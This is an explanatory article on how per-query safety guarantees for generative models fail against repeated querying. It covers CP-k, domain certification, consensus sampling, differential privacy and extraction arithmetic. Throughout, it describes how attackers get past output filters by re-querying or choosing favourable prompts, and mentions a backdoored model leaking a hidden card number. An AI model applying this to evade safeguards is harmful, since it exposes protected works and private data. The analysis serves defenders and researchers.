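# Why a Per-Query Safety Guarantee Can Fail When an Attacker Asks Many Times

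## Background: one query, many queries and a bound on a rare outcome

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other material in response to a request. Some of what it can produce is material its provider wants to withhold, such as a near copy of a copyrighted picture, a stranger's phone number from the training data, or working instructions for a weapon. Some protections against this come with a mathematical proof, which typically sets an upper limit on the chance that any one answer contains the unwanted material.

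*VA3*, a paper by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on attacks against copyright protection for image generators, calculates that if each try independently succeeds with probability 1%, about 459 tries give a 99% chance of at least one success. An attacker with a script can easily make that many requests. The calculation doesn't refute a 1% per-answer guarantee by itself, because it assumes that the attacker's actual chance on every try is 1%, while the guarantee only caps that chance at 1%. If the actual chance is lower, the attacker needs more tries.

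### Where the randomness comes from

A generative model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and the system usually draws one at random, so the same prompt sent twice may get two different answers. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, write p(y|x) for the probability of the answer y to the prompt x. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, likewise treats a model as a map from prompts to probability distributions.

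A language model draws an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, call the picking rule a decoding policy and treat the distribution over answers as a property of the model and the policy together. A high "temperature" flattens the probabilities, so unlikely tokens come up more often. Top-k sampling discards all but the k likeliest tokens at each step. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token, so one answer has probability 1 and all the others have probability 0. Diffusion image generators instead start from random noise and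 remove it step by step, so a new draw of noise gives a new picture.

How much the policy matters comes out in an example from Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. They gave Pythia 12B, an openly available language model, the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Greedy decoding reproduced 36 tokens correctly. At the next position the right token ranked only second, so greedy decoding took another one and the text wandered off. Top-k sampling sometimes picks the second-ranked token, and with it the model produced the whole passage with probability 16.2%, or about once in six queries on average. Under greedy decoding the same prompt would fail a thousand times in a row. (That doesn't make greedy decoding safe, since a passage that does come out under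 it comes out on the first try.)

### Forbidden outputs and filters

Mathematically, a forbidden output is any answer in a certain set, and someone has to define that set. This is easy for a leaked card number, because an answer either contains the digits or doesn't. It is harder for copyright, where the set contains everything "substantially similar" to the protected work. Cohen deliberately leaves that legal standard undefined so that his results hold for any reading of it. Dangerous instructions are probably harder still, since one wrong step can make a recipe useless. The probability of a forbidden output is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers in the set, so a test that looks only for word-for-word copies will underestimate it.

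If a prompt contains a protected text and asks the model to repeat it, a capable model will comply. Vyas and colleagues point out that a model with no access to the text in training would do the same. Cooper and colleagues tried the request on a larger scale with the instruction-following version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They used 3,000 passages from the training data and 3,000 from outside it, and the model repeated both kinds at equal rates. Such an answer contains the forbidden material only because the person asking supplied it, so an attack is interesting only when the prompt doesn't already give the material away.

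Many systems filter a model's draft answer before the user sees it. If the draft fails the check, some systems refuse to answer, and others draw again until a draft passes. Vyas and colleagues propose a filter called CP-k as a way to achieve near access-freeness. This property limits how much more likely an answer can be than it would be under a model trained without the protected work. CP-k compares the draft's probability under the main model with its probability under such comparison models. If the ratio is too high, it rejects the draft and draws again.

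Redrawing after each rejection can leave a higher rate of forbidden outputs than the filter's catch rate suggests. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts are forbidden, and the filter rejects 18 of them along with 482 harmless drafts. Of the 500 drafts that pass, 2 are forbidden. The filter catches 90% of the forbidden drafts, but their rate falls from 2% to 0.4% rather than 0.2%, because the rejected harmless drafts no longer count in the total. A proof about a filtered model must therefore account for the acceptance rate, the share of drafts that the filter lets through.

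### What counts as a query, a session and a success

A *query* is one prompt and the one answer the user receives. If the filter discards six drafts before a seventh passes, that is still one query, because the user sees only the seventh. A *session* is all the queries that one attacker makes, from any account, and T is the number of those queries. Someone who sends 50 queries from each of ten accounts has a session of T = 500, even if the provider's logs show ten light users. A *success*, from the attacker's side, is an answer that contains the forbidden output. Queries are *adaptive* when the attacker chooses them based on earlier answers, for instance by dropping a prompt that produced nothing close and staying with one that nearly worked.

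A *per-query guarantee* is a proven upper bound on the probability of a success in a single query. A *session guarantee* is a proven upper bound on the probability of at least one success in a session of T queries. The two are equivalent when T = 1. When T = 500, a session guarantee of 1% is a much stronger claim than a per-query guarantee of 1%, so a developer who has proved only the per-query guarantee can't quote the same figure for the session.

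Hayes and colleagues propose measuring the probability that a model produces a given passage from its training data at least once in n independent draws from the same prompt. This is a session-level quantity, but it covers only sessions in which the user repeats one prompt. It is also a measurement of a particular model, not a proven guarantee.

### The defender's bound and the attacker's

Let u be the upper bound that a per-query guarantee places on the success probability of one query. Let b be a lower bound, above zero, on the success probability of every query the attacker makes, whatever happened before. The defender proves that no query's success probability exceeds u. This proof can cover prompts that nobody has thought of yet, and it doesn't require knowing the true probability for each prompt.

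The bound u is of no use to the attacker, because the true chance of success may be anywhere from zero to u. Suppose that two services both advertise u = 1%. The first service's filter stops every forbidden answer, but the proof was too coarse to show it. At the second, the attacker has a prompt that works one time in a hundred, with an independent draw each time. After 459 queries, the attacker's chance of at least one success is zero at the first service and 99% at the second, although both gave the same true guarantee.

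The attacker therefore needs b, a single strictly positive lower bound on the success probability of every attempt. The theorem in *VA3* assumes that such a bound exists, and its result depends mostly on this assumption. Once there is such a bound, it is easy to raise the chance of at least one success by repetition, which is called amplification. Finding prompts that provide the bound is harder, and past successes don't prove that it exists, since the provider may change the model or close the account mid-session.

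The practical risk also depends on the size of b. Cooper and colleagues measured the probabilities with which Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, generates 50-token passages from books. Their thresholds for deciding that the model had memorized a passage were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Probabilities barely above these can be good evidence that the model has stored a passage, but they are too small for anyone to realistically obtain the passage by querying. At 10⁻²¹ per query, a billion queries give at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of a single success. A b of that size is strictly positive, so it satisfies the theorem, but it is harmless in practice. If b is 1%, the same theorem describes an attack that an ordinary user could carry out.

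### The attacker

The attacker assumed from here on sees answers only, may ask again, and needs one success. They have no view of the model's weights, of the probabilities that it computes or of the drafts that a filter rejected, and they can't interfere with the draw. Li and colleagues set up their attack in this way because it matches how people use commercial models, through an interface that takes a prompt and returns a result. (One of their methods for preparing prompts does use the models' internals, which is a stronger assumption, but the querying itself stays within these limits.)

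The attacker loses a little time and perhaps a small fee on a failed query. A single success may be all they want, even if it comes late. As Hayes and colleagues remark, someone who extracts a card number on the sixth attempt can exploit it as well as someone who got it on the first, provided they can tell which of the six answers is real. Card numbers and phone numbers are easy to check. In Li and colleagues' image attack, a scoring function does the checking by rating every picture returned, and the attacker keeps the best one. For dangerous instructions, the difficulty of checking may limit the attacker. A novice with 459 recipes, one of them correct, has succeeded in the sense defined above but may not know which recipe is correct.

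The same problem can arise without bad intent. Cohen's framework has a similar setup, in which a user can send a model any number of prompts and see what it returns, but the user is a careful author who fears copying by accident. If the model copies one time in a hundred on the author's ordinary prompts, copies will turn up in a long project just as they do in a long attack.

### Differential privacy

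Statisticians who publish results about people have a related problem, since each published figure may reveal a little about somebody in the data. Differential privacy is the standard way to put a number on "a little". Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one item. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

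Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means that adding or removing one item hardly changes how likely any result is. The δ allows for rare failures, and it has to be very small. With a million records, for example, a δ of one in a million would permit a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen record in full.

The simplest example is randomized response, which dates from 1965 according to *Lowering the cost of anonymization*. An interviewer asks an embarrassing yes-or-no question. The respondent flips a coin in private and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, regardless of the truth. The probability of hearing "yes" is 3/4 if the true answer is yes and 1/4 if it is no. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, about 1.1, and δ is zero. An interviewer who initially thought the true answer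 was 50% likely to be yes can be at most 75% sure of it after hearing the response.

This protection survives anything the interviewer does with the reply afterwards. Cohen states the general rule, known as post-processing, that anything computed from a differentially private result, even using outside knowledge, is differentially private with the same ε and δ. But the rule doesn't cover a second reply to the same question, because that reply comes from new coin flips and isn't computed from the first. Two replies of "yes" raise the interviewer's confidence that the true answer is "yes" from 50% to 90%.

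For a generative model, the effect of the rule depends on which step is private. If the training procedure is differentially private, its result is the whole trained model. Every answer the model later gives is then post-processing, so the bound is the same for one query as for a million. If the procedure protects only a single answer, the next answer is a new result, and the privacy losses add up.

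Even private training limits only the influence of one item in the training data, so it gives little protection to a poem that appears in five hundred documents. Cohen's theorem that private training protects against copying therefore requires a dataset in which at most one item derives from any copyrighted work. He considers this unachievable for the enormous datasets used to train general-purpose models. The US standards agency NIST reports that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have used differential privacy successfully, but that there are no common standards for judging vendors' claims. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives the agency's advice on how to assess such claims.

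## Reading a guarantee: what it bounds, for which queries and over which randomness

A developer who promises "at most a 1% chance of a forbidden output" could mean several things. The 1% could cap the probability itself, or it could follow from a comparison with another model. It could hold for every prompt or only on average, and the chance could lie in the draw of each answer or in the training of the model. An attacker with many queries may do very well under one of these meanings and get nowhere under another. These questions help to tell them apart:

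- Is the bound absolute, or relative to another model?
- Does it hold for every prompt, or on average over some collection of prompts?
- Which random choices does the probability refer to?
- Does the bound still hold once the attacker has seen earlier answers?
- Does it cover one answer or a whole session?

A relative bound limits the ratio between two models' probabilities of producing the same output. For example, a developer might prove that a model is at most 1,000 times as likely to print a card number as a reference model that never saw the number. If the reference model prints it with probability 10⁻¹², the developer's model prints it with probability at most 10⁻⁹. But if an attacker finds a prompt on which the reference model prints it 1% of the time, the bound is 10, which limits nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

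A bound on the average leak rate is a poor defence against attackers because they choose their prompts. Suppose a model always leaks on one test prompt in a hundred and never on the others. Its average leak rate is 1%, and an ordinary user whose prompts resemble the test prompts faces about a 1% risk on each prompt, but an attacker who has found a prompt that leaks succeeds every time.

The source of the randomness matters just as much. Suppose a proof gives a 1% chance of a forbidden output, taken over both the training of the model and the draw of the answer. This could mean that one training run in a hundred produces a model that leaks on every query and the rest produce models that never leak, or that every trained model leaks on one answer in a hundred. The risk from a single query is 1% in both cases. After 459 queries to the same model, the chance of at least one leak is still 1% in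 the first case but 99% in the second.

A bound that holds for every prompt, with fresh randomness for each answer, also covers prompts the attacker writes after seeing earlier answers, since those are still prompts. This fails if the answer also depends on something the proof leaves out, such as the earlier turns of a chat, so those turns must be treated as part of the prompt.

A guarantee's bound may apply to only a single answer. It may also apply to only one exact output, and tiny bounds on individual outputs can add up to a large bound for a whole set of them.

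### Near access-freeness

Near access-freeness, or NAF, is a relative bound. For every protected work C, Vyas and colleagues assume a safe model, safe_C, which had no access to C in training. A model p is k_x-near access-free on a prompt x if, for every protected work C and every answer y,

p(y|x) ≤ 2^(k_x) · safe_C(y|x).

The model is k-near access-free if a single number k is large enough for every prompt. k is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the permitted ratio, so k = 10 allows a ratio of 1,024.

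Now let E be any set of answers, for instance everything substantially similar to C. Adding up the inequality over all the answers in E gives the event bound:

p(E|x) ≤ 2^(k_x) · safe_C(E|x).

Nobody has to list the members of E for this to hold.

The comparison with a safe model reflects US copyright law, under which a similar work doesn't infringe if its author had no access to the original. Vyas and colleagues expect that a model without access to a long work would reproduce it only by accident, with a probability that shrinks exponentially with the work's length. But Cohen reports an objection by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that defendants can't excuse copying a work by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from elsewhere.

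Vyas and colleagues also consider a much weaker version of NAF, which limits the average of log2(p/safe) over the model's answers instead of its maximum. Suppose the safe model produces the work with probability 2^-100, while p produces it in 1% of its answers and otherwise behaves like the safe model. The maximum is about 93 bits, but the average is only 0.92 bits. The event bound for the average version has an extra term, δ, for answers on which the ratio is far from its average. In this example δ is 1%, which is the full probability that p produces the work.

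In both versions, the trained models are fixed and the only randomness is in sampling the answer. Vyas and colleagues note that a model's weights could encode its whole training set without violating NAF, as long as its answers don't reproduce the protected works. Unlike with differentially private training, each new answer therefore carries a new risk.

### The CP algorithm

Vyas and colleagues also show how to build a model with a NAF bound. They split the training data into two halves so that each protected work lies in only one of them, and train a model on each half, q1 and q2. For any given work, the model from the other half can serve as the safe model. Their CP algorithm (short for copy protection) gives every answer the smaller of its two probabilities and then rescales so that the total is 1:

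p(y|x) = min{q1(y|x), q2(y|x)} / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of the minima over all answers. It measures how much the two models overlap on the prompt, from 0 if they have no possible answer in common to 1 if they agree completely. The minimum is never larger than the safe model's probability, so p(y|x) is at most 1/Z(x) times that probability, and k_x is at most log2(1/Z(x)).

An example from their paper shows why this can work well. Suppose q1 recites one poem half the time, q2 recites a different poem half the time, and otherwise both draw from the same distribution of harmless answers. Neither model ever produces the other's poem, so the minimum for both poems is zero. The minima of the harmless answers add up to 1/2, so CP doubles them to make the probabilities sum to 1. The resulting model never recites either poem, and k_x = 1.

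If the same poem is in both halves, though, both models may recite it, and taking the minimum does not remove it. For a work that appears in up to m items, Vyas and colleagues split the data into m + 1 parts, so that at least one part does not contain it, and take the minimum over all m + 1 models. A poem that appears in five hundred documents would require 501 models, each trained on a small fraction of the data. Adding a model can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the overlap tends to shrink and k_x tends to grow.

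### CP-k and the acceptance rate

Computing Z(x) requires summing a probability over every possible answer, which is infeasible for long texts or pictures. The rejection filter CP-k avoids this sum. It draws a draft y from the main model p, which may have trained on all the data. It accepts y if p(y|x) is at most 2^k times the probability of y under each of the comparison models, and otherwise redraws until a draft passes.

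Let ν(x) be the acceptance rate on prompt x. Redrawing divides the probability of every acceptable answer by ν(x), so the final probability of an answer is at most 2^k/ν(x) times its safe probability. In other words, CP-k satisfies NAF on prompt x with

k_x = k + log2(1/ν(x)).

Suppose that the safe model produces something too similar to a protected work with probability 2^-100, that the threshold is k = 10, and that the filter accepts one draft in 16. Then k_x = 10 + 4 = 14, and the chance of a forbidden output is at most 2^14 · 2^-100 = 2^-86, or about one in 10²⁶. Now suppose the attacker finds a prompt that raises the safe model's probability of such an output to 2^-12, perhaps by describing the work in detail or quoting part of it. If the threshold and acceptance rate stay the same, the bound becomes 2^14 · 2^-12 = 4. The model still satisfies NAF on this prompt, but a bound above 1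 doesn't rule out copying every time.

The figures from Vyas and colleagues' image experiment also depend on the safe probability. They planted many copies of two images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and ran CP-k with k = 500. The filter accepted 96.5% of the drafts and, as far as they could tell, rejected exactly the near copies. This gives a k_x below 501, which allows a ratio of up to 2^501. The bound for an exact copy is still below 2^-7000, because they estimate that a safe model produces any particular picture, pixel for pixel, with a probability of about 2^-7680. They point out that this figure covers only verbatim copies. Recognisable near copies have a larger combined safe probability, which they don't estimate.

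That image model took no prompt, so it had a single acceptance rate. A prompted model has a different rate for each prompt, and the attacker picks the prompt. Keep k = 10 and the safe probability at 2^-100, but let the attacker use a prompt on which the main model recites the protected work almost every time, so that only one draft in 2^90 passes. Then k_x is 100 and the bound is 1. The provider hasn't changed the threshold, and the prompt hasn't made the safe model any likelier to copy. (No real system would draw 2^90 drafts for one answer. It would have to give up at some point, and what it does then lies outside the proof for CP-k.)

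The theorems for CP and CP-k only give a value of k_x for each prompt, so the k in CP-k is not the k of a k-near access-free (k-NAF) model, which must hold for all prompts at once. If the two comparison models have no answer in common for some prompt, no model can satisfy NAF with a finite k. Cohen similarly notes that the attack Li and colleagues ran against CP-k leaves open whether a fixed k would prevent copying.

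Reporting an average k_x doesn't close this gap. In a language experiment, Vyas and colleagues applied CP to one token at a time and measured k_x on the beginnings of texts from the training data. For their larger, 350-million-parameter model, k_x averaged 0.228 bits per token. The uncertainty about the next token averaged 3.2 bits, so the protected model seems to stay close to the safe one. From this they roughly estimated that the probability of copying falls exponentially with the length of the text, but they warned that their assumptions wouldn't strictly hold.

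Such assumptions are most likely to fail on memorized passages. Suppose that at one point in a protected text, the model that has seen it gives the correct next token a probability of 99%, and the safe model gives it 5%. The smaller probability is 5% for that token and adds up to at most 1% over all the others. After rescaling, CP gives the correct token a probability of at least 5/6, or 83%, and k_x is above 4 bits. If this happens at 50 tokens in a row, the combined model reproduces the passage with a probability of at least about 1 in 9,000, compared with about 2^-216 for the safe model. A few thousand such passages would hardly change an average over a large dataset, but an attacker would look for them.

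NAF's bound covers every prompt, so it still holds after earlier answers, but the safe model's probability of reproducing the work may not stay small. An attacker who has the first page of a work can paste it into the next prompt, and even a model that never saw the work may then be more likely to continue it correctly. Cohen summarizes NAF as protecting against a single prompt that is independent of the training data, with no guarantee against many prompts. He also proves that CP can fail on a single prompt that contains only a work's unprotected ideas.

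### Domain certification

NAF gives the safe model the same prompt as the main model, which lets the attacker influence both. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) compares the main model with one that doesn't see the prompt. The aim is to keep a chatbot on its subject, so that a medical assistant, for instance, won't explain how to commit tax fraud. A model has a certificate for a response y if its probability of giving y is at most ε_y on every possible prompt. It has a domain certificate for a set of forbidden responses if the same bound ε holds for every response in the set.

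Their algorithm, called VALID, uses a large general model L and a small guide model G, which has trained only on texts about the permitted subject. L drafts a response of N tokens. VALID accepts it if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) times G(y), where k is now an allowance per token. If the draft fails, VALID draws again, up to a maximum of R drafts (Emde and colleagues write T), and then declines to answer. The resulting system M satisfies

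M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · R · G(y).

The prompt x doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so rewording a request can't loosen the bound. For a forbidden reply of 50 tokens with G(y) = 2^-400, an allowance of k = 5 and a single draft, the bound is 2^250 · 2^-400 = 2^-150 for every prompt. If an attacker makes L almost certain to give the reply, L(y|x) exceeds the allowed multiple of G(y), and VALID rejects the reply whenever it comes up. Emde and colleagues observe that a successful attacker therefore has to keep the reply unlikely.

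The drawback is that G can't assess a reply in its context. In the paper's example, "Once a year." is a good response from a tax chatbot to a question about filing deadlines, but VALID may also accept it when someone asks the bot how often to shower.

The factor R comes from the internal retries. Each draft adds at most 2^(kN) · G(y) to the probability of the forbidden reply, and there are at most R drafts, so the bound grows in proportion to R. Going from one draft to eight adds three bits, which raises the bound in the example from 2^-150 to 2^-147. In return, the system refuses less often. If each draft on an ordinary question fails half the time, the system refuses half the time with one draft and once in 256 times with eight. On a prompt where each draft fails with probability φ, the exact factor for an acceptable reply is (1 − φ^R)/(1 − φ), which is also the average number of drafts.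 Without a cap on R, this becomes 1/(1 − φ), the same 1/ν(x) that appears in CP-k. The cap keeps the factor from growing without limit on a hostile prompt, because VALID refuses after R failed drafts, while CP-k keeps drawing.

The cap limits only what happens within one query, though. An attacker who gets a refusal can send the prompt again. Ten queries to a system with R = 1 give the attacker at least as good a chance of seeing a particular reply as one query to a system with R = 10.

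VALID's certificate also bounds each response separately, a weakness that NAF's event bound avoids. Suppose some forbidden instructions have 30 places where either of two words would do, so that they exist in 2^30 versions, about a billion. If each version has a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the bound on the probability of producing any of them is about 11%. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the bounds over the whole set of forbidden responses is intractable, and they certify against a finite list of sample responses instead.

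This affects how to read their example risk assessment. They imagine a system that handles ten requests a second and a provider that can tolerate one out-of-domain response a year, and they recommend an ε of about 10⁻⁹. Ten requests a second is 315 million a year, so any one listed response would appear at most about 0.3 times a year on average. But the certificate bounds each response on the list separately. For a list of 1,000 responses, the same arithmetic only guarantees an average of at most 315 appearances a year in total, although many of the responses would probably have much smaller bounds than the worst one.

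Tight certificates also reduce performance. Emde and colleagues tested a medical version with Llama 3 8B as the main model and a single draft per query. Without the filter, it scored 73.4% on a benchmark of biomedical questions. With ε = 10⁻⁵ the score was 66.7%, and with ε = 10⁻¹⁰ it fell to 47.7%, because VALID rejected more of the correct answers.

### Consensus sampling

A provider may have several models without knowing which of them are safe. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) combines n models, assuming that at least s of them are safe. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random, samples a draft from it and computes the draft's probability under all n models. It accepts the draft with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all n. If it accepts no draft in R rounds, it abstains.

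With three models, two of them safe, the algorithm always accepts a harmless draft if all three give it the same probability, because the ratio is 1. If the third model is malicious, it might give an unsafe draft a probability of 0.9 while each safe model gives it 10⁻⁶. The two smallest probabilities then average 10⁻⁶ and all three average about 0.3, so the ratio is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ and the algorithm accepts the draft about three times in a million.

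By the theorem, for any fixed prompt and any set U of unsafe answers, the chance of an answer in U is at most R times the average chance under the s safest models. If the two safe models each have a risk of one in a million on the prompt and R is 4, the combined risk is at most four in a million, whatever the third model does. Picking one of the three models at random could give a risk of one in three. The bound covers whole sets of answers, unlike VALID's certificate, and U doesn't have to be defined in advance. With s = 1, the method closely resembles CP because it favours answers in proportion to their smallest probability under any model.

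R again counts hidden drafts, and lowering it leads to more refusals. If the two safe models overlap by 0.2, where 1 means full agreement, the algorithm refuses with probability at most 0.9^R. Guaranteeing fewer than one refusal in ten then requires R = 22, which multiplies the risk bound by 22. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap may be exponentially small for long texts from current language models, so the algorithm would refuse nearly everything in that case.

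The bound is relative to a baseline risk, and the prompt can raise that baseline. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model, than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. A backdoor in one of three models leaves the other two safe, but some jailbreaks work on many models. If a prompt raises the risk of all three models to 30%, the bound with R = 4 is 1.2, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

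Kalai and colleagues state that their bounds apply to each prompt separately and that repeated sampling may let leaked information or unsafe responses accumulate. They leave the extension to several interactions for future work. Under their leakage bound, the unsafe models can influence each response by at most log2(R + 1) bits, which is 2.3 bits for R = 4. In their image experiment, the malicious model hid a 67-bit card number in its pictures. The combined system returned none of these pictures on 30 prompts, but the leakage bound alone doesn't rule out that about 29 responses could together reveal the whole number.

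After a small change to such an algorithm, its proof may no longer apply. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant of consensus sampling that keeps its rejected drafts. If no draft passes, one version chooses at random whether to abstain or return one of the rejected drafts. This reduces refusals, but Kalai and colleagues' bound requires every returned answer to have passed the test, so the variant needs its own proof.

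### The guarantees side by side

For both versions of NAF below, the bound refers to the maximum ratio.

| Question | NAF with a fixed k | CP-k | Domain certificate (VALID) | Consensus sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute or relative? | Relative to a safe model with the same prompt | Relative to a safe model with the same prompt | Absolute for each response, calculated from a guide model without the prompt | Relative to the s safest models with the same prompt |
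| Every prompt or an average? | Every prompt, same factor 2^k | Every prompt, but the factor 2^k/ν(x) varies | Every prompt, same bound | Every prompt, same factor R |
| Which outputs? | Any set | Any set | Each listed response separately | Any set |
| Which random choices? | Draw of the answer | Draws of the drafts | Draws of the drafts | Draws of the drafts and acceptance |
| After earlier answers? | Holds, but the safe probability may rise | Holds, but the safe probability and the factor may rise | Holds unchanged | Holds, but the risk of the safest models may rise |
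| One answer or a session? | One answer | One answer | One answer | One answer |

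## From one query to many: how the chance of a success grows and what that requires

NAF, domain certificates and consensus sampling all limit the attacker's chance of success in a single answer. An attacker's session contains T answers, and the attacker wins if any of them contains the forbidden output. Two short proofs extend the analysis from a single query to the session, one giving an upper bound on the session risk and the other a lower bound.

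Both proofs follow the probability that every query so far has failed. Call it F_t after t queries, so that F_0 = 1. For the first t queries to fail, the first t − 1 must fail and then query t must fail too. Therefore

F_t = F_(t−1) · (1 − p_t),

where p_t is the chance that query t succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. Applying this T times gives

session risk = 1 − F_T = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) ··· (1 − p_T).

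This equation holds even if the queries aren't independent. The attacker may rewrite the prompt after every failure, and p_t already includes the effect. The equation uses only histories in which every earlier query failed, because nothing after the first success can change the result.

### The defender's ceiling

Suppose the per-query guarantee holds whatever happened earlier in the session, so that no p_t exceeds u. Every factor in the product is then at least 1 − u, and

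session risk ≤ 1 − (1 − u)^T.

A simpler bound comes from looking at one query at a time. Query t lowers the probability of unbroken failure by F_(t−1) · p_t, which is at most u because F_(t−1) can't exceed 1. T queries can therefore lower it by at most T · u in total, and

session risk ≤ T · u.

The two bounds are nearly equal while T · u is small. With u = 10⁻⁶ and 1,000 queries, the first gives 0.09995% and the second 0.1%. At T · u = 1, the second gives 100%, which is uninformative, while the first still gives about 63%.

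The simpler bound, T · u, needs a weaker assumption, though. Suppose an image service has 100 pictures, one of them forbidden, and serves them in random order without repeating any within a session. Before the session starts, each of the 100 queries has a 1% chance of delivering the forbidden picture. Someone who asks 100 times is certain to see it, so the second formula's 100% is correct and the first formula's 63% is too low. The first formula requires each query's chance to stay within u after any run of failures, but here the chance rises with every failure, from 1/100 to 1/99 and so on up to 1. For T · u, it is enough that each query's chance stays within u when averaged over all the ways the session might have gone so far.

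If the bound differs from prompt to prompt, the defender can add the separate bounds. For a fixed list of T prompts and a model that satisfies NAF with a fixed k, the session risk is at most 2^k times the sum, over those prompts, of the safe model's probability of producing a forbidden output. A thousand prompts on which the safe model would practically never copy may add less to this sum than a single prompt that quotes half the work.

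### The attacker's floor

The second proof reverses the inequality. Suppose that after any run of failures the next query still succeeds with probability at least b. Each factor is then at most 1 − b, so

session risk ≥ 1 − (1 − b)^T.

For any b above zero, the right-hand side approaches 1 as T grows. This is Theorem 1 of Li and colleagues. In their notation, for any ε between 0 and 1, the attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if

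T > log_(1−σ) ε,

where σ is a strictly positive lower bound on the success probability that every single attempt shares. Their σ is b, and ε is the chance of ending the session with nothing. The condition on T comes from requiring (1 − σ)^T < ε and solving for T. A logarithm to the base 1 − σ is awkward to compute, but it equals ln ε / ln(1 − σ). With σ and ε both at 1% this gives 458.2, so 459 queries are enough.

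*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same calculation to memorization. Extracting a training passage with probability p takes at least log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z) independent queries, where p_z is the chance of producing the exact passage in one query. The passage that Pythia 12B produced with probability 16.2% would take 27 queries for a 99% chance of extraction. Counting near copies as successes can only raise the chance per query and lower the number of queries needed. Every p_t equals p_z here because the attacker repeats one prompt and the draws are independent. Li and colleagues' theorem also covers an attacker who changes the prompt each time, as long as no prompt's chance of success falls below the lower bound.

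### How many queries it takes

The table gives the number of queries for three success probabilities.

| Success probability of each query | Most queries with a session risk of at most 1% | Queries for a 50% risk | Queries for a 99% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 69 | 459 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 6,932 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10,050 | 693,147 | 4,605,168 |

How to read the table depends on whether the probability in the first column is an upper or a lower bound. If a defender has proved an upper bound of u = 10⁻⁴ after any history, no attacker can reach a 50% chance of success with fewer than 6,932 queries, and some may never reach it. If an attacker has a lower bound of b = 10⁻⁴, 6,932 queries are enough for a 50% chance, and fewer may be enough.

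For small probabilities p, the last two columns are close to 0.7/p and 4.6/p, so if a success is a hundred times rarer, the attacker needs a hundred times as many queries. At one query a second, 459 queries take less than eight minutes and 4.6 million take 53 days. Using ten accounts in parallel would cut the 53 days to about five. A per-query probability of one in a million would therefore stop someone typing prompts by hand, but a patient attacker with a script could still succeed.

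Whether a per-query guarantee protects a session depends on how u compares with 1/T. If u is a tenth of 1/T, the session risk is at most 10%. That limit rises to about 63% at u = 1/T and 99.995% at u = 10/T. To keep the risk of a million-query session within 1%, a provider needs a u of at most about 10⁻⁸.

Some guarantees pass this test by a wide margin. Suppose u = 2^-180 for every prompt and an attacker sends 10¹² queries. Since 10¹² is slightly less than 2^40, the session risk is below 2^40 · 2^-180 = 2^-140, or about 7 × 10⁻⁴³. Each doubling of the number of queries doubles the bound, which removes one bit of protection, so a trillion queries remove only about 40 of the 180 bits. Bounds this small are plausible for long works. If the safe model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 1/16, it produces the whole passage with probability 2^-200, and a k_x of 20 then gives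 u = 2^-180. The attacker would do better to look for a prompt that makes the passage easier to guess than to send more queries.

A milder version of the two-poem example from Vyas and colleagues shows how far a protection can move a model along this scale. Two nearly identical models each print a different copyrighted text in 1% of their answers. An attacker would need 459 queries to either model for a 99% chance of obtaining its text. The CP model, which combines the two, prints each text at most about 1.01 times as often as the model without access to that text, which should practically never print it. The CP model differs from each original by only about 1%, but repeated queries to it should practically never produce either text.

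The domain certificates that Emde and colleagues tested fall between these extremes. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the guarantee keeps the risk of any one listed response at or below 1% for about 1,000 queries, and with ε = 10⁻¹⁰ for about 100 million. Tightening ε to 10⁻¹⁰ lowered their medical system's benchmark score by 19 points.

These ceilings hold whatever the attacker does. The floor applies to a real attack only if success stays possible and each query involves a new random draw. The attacker must also be able to keep asking and to recognise a success, and one success must be enough. If any of these conditions fails, asking repeatedly can help the attacker much less than the table suggests, or not at all.

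### A chance that doesn't fade away

A positive chance of success on every query does not make eventual success certain if the chances shrink too fast. Suppose an attacker's first query succeeds with probability 1/2², the second with probability 1/3², the third with probability 1/4², and so on, each given that all earlier queries have failed. The probability that every query fails is the product of the factors 1 − 1/t², each of which equals (t − 1)(t + 1)/t². Most terms cancel, leaving (n + 1)/(2n) after the query with chance 1/n². The session risk is therefore 1/2 − 1/(2n), which is 49.5% after 99 queries and never reaches 50%.

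If the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but the probability that the first n queries all fail is 1/(n + 1). The attacker therefore has a 99% chance of at least one success after 99 queries, and this chance approaches 1 as the number of queries grows.

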